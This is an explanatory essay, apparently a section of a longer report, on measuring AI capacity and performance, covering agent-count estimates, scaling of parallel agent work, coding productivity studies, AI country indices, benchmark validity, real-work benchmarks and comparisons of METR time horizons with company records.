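The number of agents is the closest AI equivalent of a troop total. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the hardware built over the next two years could support, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this memory limits chip production. They then calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make with that memory, and multiplied by the number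 of agents each chip could run at once.

With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 million to 170 million sessions running nonstop, since each runs 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion sessions, equal in hours to 8 billion workers. Stewart presents nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

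These figures are bean counts, as Li and Bye largely acknowledge by saying they compare only working hours. A session of a weak model counts as much as a session of a strong one, just as a T-34 tank once counted as much as an M1A1. The estimate also assumes that every chip is in use, though data centres may take longer to build than chips.

Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share of the higher-quality agents would be equivalent to 28 million to 140 million employees, compared with roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Developers would use some of the other 80% for training and research. At current prices, the 20% would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue is on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that or prices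 fall, many of the agents would have no paid work.

Other methods give very different totals. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put the number at about 7 million in October 2025, but a method based on the computing power of the human brain gave about 100,000. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post about such estimates, a reader recalled Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

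### A hundred times the agents

Even an accurate head-count doesn't give the amount of work done, because agents working at the same time get in each other's way. They try the same ideas, wait for each other's results and compete for the same computers. A simple model of this is:

output = q × N^λ

Here N is the number of agents, q is the productivity of each one and λ measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, twice as many agents do twice as much. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of N, so 100 times the agents produce only 10 times the output.

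| λ | Output with 10 times the agents | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

Lanchester's square law gives the number of soldiers an exponent of 2, so an army half the size of its opponent needs soldiers who are four times as effective to match it. If the exponent on the number of AI agents, λ, is 0.5, half as many agents need to be only 1.41 times as productive to do the same research. Numbers would then matter less than quality in AI research, whereas they matter more under the square law, which is a good reason not to apply military intuitions about force size to AI research.

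In the formula, uncertainty about λ also matters more than uncertainty about the number of agents. Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of 70, but with λ at 0.5 this changes the output by a factor of only 8.4. If a company increases its agents a thousandfold, changing λ from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the output by a factor of 16. The right value of λ surely differs between tasks. The work of answering a million separate customers can be divided almost perfectly among agents, while the next step in research often depends on the result of the last experiment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a July 2026 report that argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even if AI research were fully automated.

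Parallel work can help when agents share what they find. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked on an AI safety problem, ran experiments and posted their findings to a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. This result doesn't give a value for λ, because that would require comparing the nine agents with one agent or with ninety.

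### Where the extra code goes

Software companies provide better evidence on how extra AI work turns into results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

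AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared changes in each developer's output with changes in coworkers' output in the same months, and their preferred estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold. That figure is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. The pull requests also became larger, which is evidence that people weren't just splitting their work to meet the target.

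Spending per developer on the main AI tool grew about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. Fitting the power law to these figures gives a λ of 0.18. This is only a rough comparison, because spending isn't a count of agents and the developers would have written many of the pull requests anyway.

Pull requests across the company more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some reassurance about quality, though this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet.

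*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effects of AI tools from writing code through to finished products. It used data on more than 100,000 developers and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of AI tools, their commits (recorded changes to code) were up by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on was up by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but their total usage in the first three months didn't grow. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

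Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal shares in a single stage of production, an assumption made here for illustration, the formula is:

output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the AI's output and H is human effort, both relative to a starting level of 1.

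| AI output | Human effort | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.52 |

Under the power law, adding agents always helps a little. Here, final output cannot rise above 1.26 unless people do more or the company needs less from them. The number of agents hardly matters to a company near that limit, which would gain more from reviewing code faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

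Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tracking such effects directly, because capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI has taken over. One of their measures is capital's share of spending on AI research. They also want to know whether human oversight is keeping pace.

### Ranking countries

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is an AI counterpart to the CINC. It scores countries in eight areas, including research, infrastructure and public opinion, and combines the results into a total out of 100, using weights that users can change. In the late 2025 edition, the United States scored about 79, China 37 and India 22. The next six countries scored between 16 and 17.3, with South Korea about 0.6 points ahead of the United Kingdom.

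Changing the weights can reverse the order of two countries. Suppose one country leads another by g points overall but trails by d points in one area. If a user moves a share x of the total weight to that area, taking it from all areas in proportion to their weights, the lead becomes (1 − x)g − xd. The order reverses when x is greater than g/(g + d). In the table, d is 20.

| Pair | Overall gap | Weight needed to reverse the order (%) |
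|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 42 | 68 |
| China and India | 15 | 43 |
| South Korea and United Kingdom | 0.6 | 3 |

A modest change in the weights wouldn't remove the American lead. Even if China led by the maximum of 100 points in some area, a user would have to move 30% of the weight to that area to put China first. But South Korea's lead over the United Kingdom depends almost entirely on the chosen weights, so a government shouldn't celebrate or regret a move of a few places in that part of the table.

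Changing the weights doesn't test the choice of indicators. Totals of research papers or investment favour large countries, as the CINC does, while figures per head favour small, rich ones. Scholars could at least check the CINC against the outcomes of disputes. But no result could show that India's third place in an index of AI vibrancy was wrong until the publisher said what a vibrant country should achieve, such as wider use of AI by its firms or better models from its laboratories.

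## Do adjusted AI measures predict performance in real work?

Unlike an index of AI vibrancy, a measure of model capability can be proven wrong, because firms use models for paid work and can judge the results. Researchers rarely compare scores with those results. Most checks on adjusted scores use other benchmarks, and most studies of real work report a raw success rate without testing which score would have predicted it.

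### How to test an adjustment

An adjusted score should agree with independent measures of the same ability, and it should forecast results better than the raw score does on data not used to fit it. Testers should set their rules before they see the results and check that their conclusion still holds when they remove doubtful inputs.

Dupuy's quality values show why an adjusted measure must be tested on new data. A value calculated from a battle's result will always reproduce that result. Similarly, a firm that tunes an adjusted score on last year's projects can't tell whether the score predicts performance until it tests it on this year's projects.

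Some of the measures above pass some of the checks on this list. Zhu's factors predicted held-out benchmark scores slightly better than a plain average did, and the ECI tracks METR's time horizons fairly well. However, removing six suspect benchmarks considerably changed Zhu's estimates of price trends. None of these checks measured how models perform in real work.

Agreement with other measures is the easiest requirement to meet, because most capability scores rise together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure. Two reasoning tests often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, though they should if both measure reasoning. Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed only weakly even when they tested the same concept.

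BBQ-accuracy, one of the bias tests, ranked models in an order closer to that of the reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests. Developers often report it as their only bias result, so a buyer who relies on it may mostly learn which model reasons best. The study covers raw scores on single questions and answers, not long tasks with tools. It shows that a high correlation with other benchmarks is weak evidence that an adjusted score measures the right ability, because a test of the wrong ability can also correlate highly with them.

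Benchmark designers often offer no evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented such evidence, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

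Some benchmark scores predict performance poorly because designers took the questions from convenient sources. For example, examiners writing a mathematics test for students without calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how well it handles awkward ones. Bean and colleagues checked whether benchmark designers offered evidence of validity, but did not judge its quality. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, but combining its score with others in an index can't supply the evidence.

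### Forecasting individual tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), a method with a better record of prediction than most adjustments. Zhou and colleagues chose 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. For each one, they wrote a rubric that a language model uses to rate how much of that ability a task demands.

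The researchers then plot each model's success rate against the demand level for each of 18 abilities, and these curves make up the model's profile. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks that demand level 2 in logical reasoning but only 30% of those at level 4. A legal question with several nested exceptions, rated 4, would get a low forecast even if the model averages 80% on law tests. In practice, a statistical program uses past results to estimate how all 18 demands together affect each model's chance of success.

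The ADeLe Team reports the accuracy of these forecasts as an AUROC. This is the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the method ranked 85% of those pairs of questions correctly, not that 85% of its forecasts were correct.

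| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.825 | 0.797 |

The average falls by only about 0.03 on tasks that the program hadn't seen. A raw benchmark average assigns every question the same chance of success, so it can't predict which questions a system is more likely to get right. The adjustment clearly improves these forecasts. The ADeLe Team adds that a single dimension, such as the time a task takes a person, predicts less well than the full set. It criticises the ECI for using only one dimension and for a scale that shifts whenever Epoch adds models or benchmarks.

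The 15 models are old, though, with o1 among the newest, and they answered benchmark questions instead of doing jobs with tools. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the forecasts are too optimistic. If a method's forecast of success is 20 points too high for every task, it still ranks the tasks just as well, but a manager who uses the forecasts to plan staffing will hire too few people. The ADeLe Team is asking for help with a newer version that covers agents.

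### Developers and maintainers

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up real work comes from experiments that assign it at random. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI, according to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by METR's Joel Becker. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

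METR's follow-up with later tools, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the benefit, because 30–50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

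Both trials measure a real outcome that a score ought to predict, though neither compares a raw score with an adjusted one. These outcomes are also unlikely to hit a ceiling, whereas METR's expanded task suite was already nearly saturated when METR wrote its *february 2026 progress report* (2026). The first trial also shows that a survey of users is a poor substitute for measurement, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hurt.

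METR has also compared automatic test results with the opinions of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. In a small 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on about 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its changes was ready to merge. A larger comparison in March 2026 used AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

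That estimate adjusts for how strict the reviewers were. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which their projects had already accepted. If they accept 34% of an agent's passing changes and 68% of the human fixes, the agent's adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%.

For the projects METR studied, the adjusted figure is a much better guide to mergeable work than the raw pass rate. It is unclear whether halving a pass rate would also improve forecasts for other projects or newer models, since the agents dated from 2024 and 2025. The agents also could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected changes might have been accepted after one round of corrections.

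### Work that a client would pay for

A tester can start from real jobs instead of adjusting an easy test. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects from freelance platforms in 23 sectors, including architecture, video editing and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a human's and judge whether a client would pay for it. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reports a best result of 2.5% at launch in late 2025 and 4.17% in June 2026.

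The index has 240 projects, so the record went from six projects to ten, an increase that could be partly luck. Progress is also hard to see in scores this close to zero. An agent that used to complete a third of a typical project and now completes two-thirds has improved a great deal, but the client still won't pay. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index, says that agents finish parts of the projects but rarely deliver a whole project reliably. The figure also predates GPT-6 Astra.

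The research firm SemiAnalysis released a newer benchmark, GDPx, on 2 November 2026, and the best model scored 12%. According to Under30CEO, GDPx covers eleven fields, weights them equally and normally allows eight hours per task. In one task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. SemiAnalysis contrasts this with OpenAI's GDPval, where the prompt contains everything the model needs.

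Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. If Claude Opus 5.5, the top model overall, also scored zero in both, it must have averaged about 14.7% in the other nine fields to reach its overall score of 12%. It also led in trading and chip design, while Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra led in materials science. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity, so those scores reflect both what the model can do and what customers are allowed to do with it.

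A strict pass mark can account for much of a low score. When AA-Briefcase, the set of business projects in the Artificial Analysis index, came out, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the marking criteria than any other model. Yet The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met all of them on just 3% of the tasks. If a model has an 85% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria, it has only about a 4% chance of meeting all 20. Which figure matters more to a client depends on whether they can fix a couple of small faults in a report or must file it as it stands.

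A program can't check whether research is good enough. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team mostly from Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their credit for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

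All four studies report raw success rates on tasks closer to paid work than those in ordinary benchmarks. None checks whether a composite index or an ability profile would have predicted those rates better than a single benchmark score. Readers could use the GDPx data to start testing this, by checking whether coding benchmarks alone predict the software results better than a general index does.

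### Company records against the trend

One adjusted measure, the ECI, has been compared more directly with data from real work. People who write about AI forecasts often convert ECI scores into time horizons, using a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such estimates with records from inside Google and OpenAI. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The ECI-based estimates were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

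Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He accepts that the charts may be accurate for the benchmarks. But he objects to forecasters using the charts to predict AI's effect on AI research, where he thinks they mislead about both the present level and the rate of growth.

OpenAI's records come from its researchers' everyday use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains that an AI classifier estimates how long a person would need for each task and judges whether the agent succeeded, and that cases with uncertain outcomes are excluded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives updated figures. Between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to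 eight hours.

A rough calculation shows why the choice of success rate matters so much here. The calculation fits METR's S-curve to each month's two figures, placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

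The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, but this may be a coincidence because he used more data and a correction. By the five-point rule, the ECI's rise of 14 points a year should have multiplied the 80% horizon by about 3.1 over those seven months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year, which implies a factor of 3.8. The index therefore correctly predicted that the 80% horizon would rise, but the predicted rise was much too fast. The company's records at 50% success are considerably closer to the trend.

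The 80% row is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter of the two groups. Still, agents could plausibly have become much better at hard tasks while continuing to fail some easy ones. Users who check every result would notice the improvement, while those who want to stop checking would notice the remaining failures.

On 20 November, METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on a suite with much longer tasks than before. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

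The models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This supports Naam's view that a horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers doesn't apply to the rest of research. It also supports METR's view that the horizon is still growing exponentially on the tasks it covers.

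Anthropic's version of the ECI, a composite index, has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier METR report, on Anthropic, similarly warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR, which had good reason for doubt after its first developer trial, treated this as very weak evidence.

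### Why the numbers may disagree

Part of the gap comes from measuring tasks by how long they take newcomers. METR's tasks are self-contained, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knows the code might need a fraction of that time, as little as a tenth according to estimates Naam cites. Dividing METR's horizons by ten would shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to 3.3-fold.

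Dividing every figure by ten brings the forecast much closer to the company's records. But ten is the top of the estimated range, and choosing it after seeing the gap breaks the rule about deciding on an adjustment in advance. The division also can't explain why the horizon at OpenAI grew more slowly than the trend, because it doesn't change the growth rate.

The two sources also define success differently. METR's time-horizon tasks mostly have automatic scoring, while OpenAI's classifier uses the record of a session to estimate whether the researcher got what they wanted. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks also involved at least one human intervention. If an agent succeeded on 40% of such tasks but needed help for half of those successes, its unaided success rate would be 20%.

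Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve. Suppose an agent completes 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, all of the same length. If routine tasks fall from 70% to 40% of what researchers delegate, the agent's success rate drops from 62% to 44% even though its ability hasn't changed. Capability could therefore be growing faster than the company's figures.

The shift could also go the other way. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the improvement. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so the mix of tasks can strongly affect the overall success rate. Naam's correction for impossible and ambiguous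 requests doesn't remove this problem. OpenAI could reduce it by publishing the success rate for a fixed mix of tasks, just as statisticians adjust death rates for age before comparing countries.

Given these replies, the 33-fold figure is a poor estimate of how much METR's chart overstates capability. But a horizon read off an index still needs converting before it is applied to a company's work, since an ECI-based horizon is currently too long for that purpose by a large and uncertain factor. Naam's comparison also doesn't show whether the index forecasts better or worse than a single raw benchmark score would, because nobody has tested both against the same records.

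### A study that would settle it for one use

A software company that wants to know which AI model can fix bugs in its own code could test three ways of forecasting whether a maintainer will accept a fix. The raw forecast is the model's pass rate on a public benchmark. The discounted forecast multiplies that rate by the share of passing fixes that maintainers accepted in a trial period. The third forecast uses an ability profile like ADeLe's to estimate a separate probability for each bug.

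The company would finalize all three formulas, then randomly assign the next 1,200 bug reports to six models, 200 each. At least two of the models should come out after the formulas are final. Random assignment prevents anyone from sending the hard bugs to a favourite model. The maintainers wouldn't know which model had written a fix, and the company would mix in some human fixes to measure how strict the maintainers are. Each agent would get one round of comments before the final decision, as a human contributor would. At half an hour each, reviewing the AI fixes would take about 600 hours.

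Log loss, the measure Carroll and Kenkel used for military disputes, can then score the forecasts. Suppose a model's benchmark pass rate is 70% and maintainers accept 35% of its fixes. Half of the bugs are easy and half are hard, and maintainers accept 55% of the fixes for easy bugs and 15% for hard ones. If the second and third forecasts get these rates right, the scores are as follows (lower is better).

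| Forecast | Probability given to each bug | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 70% | 0.91 |
| Discounted pass rate | 35% | 0.65 |
| Ability profile | 55% if easy, 15% if hard | 0.56 |

In this example, most of the gain comes from the discount, which requires only a record of past decisions, so a more elaborate adjustment should have to outperform both the discount and the raw score. The company would state in advance how large an improvement would justify the work of rating every bug, and would check that the improvement also appears for the two newest models. It would then repeat the analysis without any benchmarks that might be contaminated. If the profile falls short, the company can keep the discount and recalculate it from its own merge records when it tries another model.
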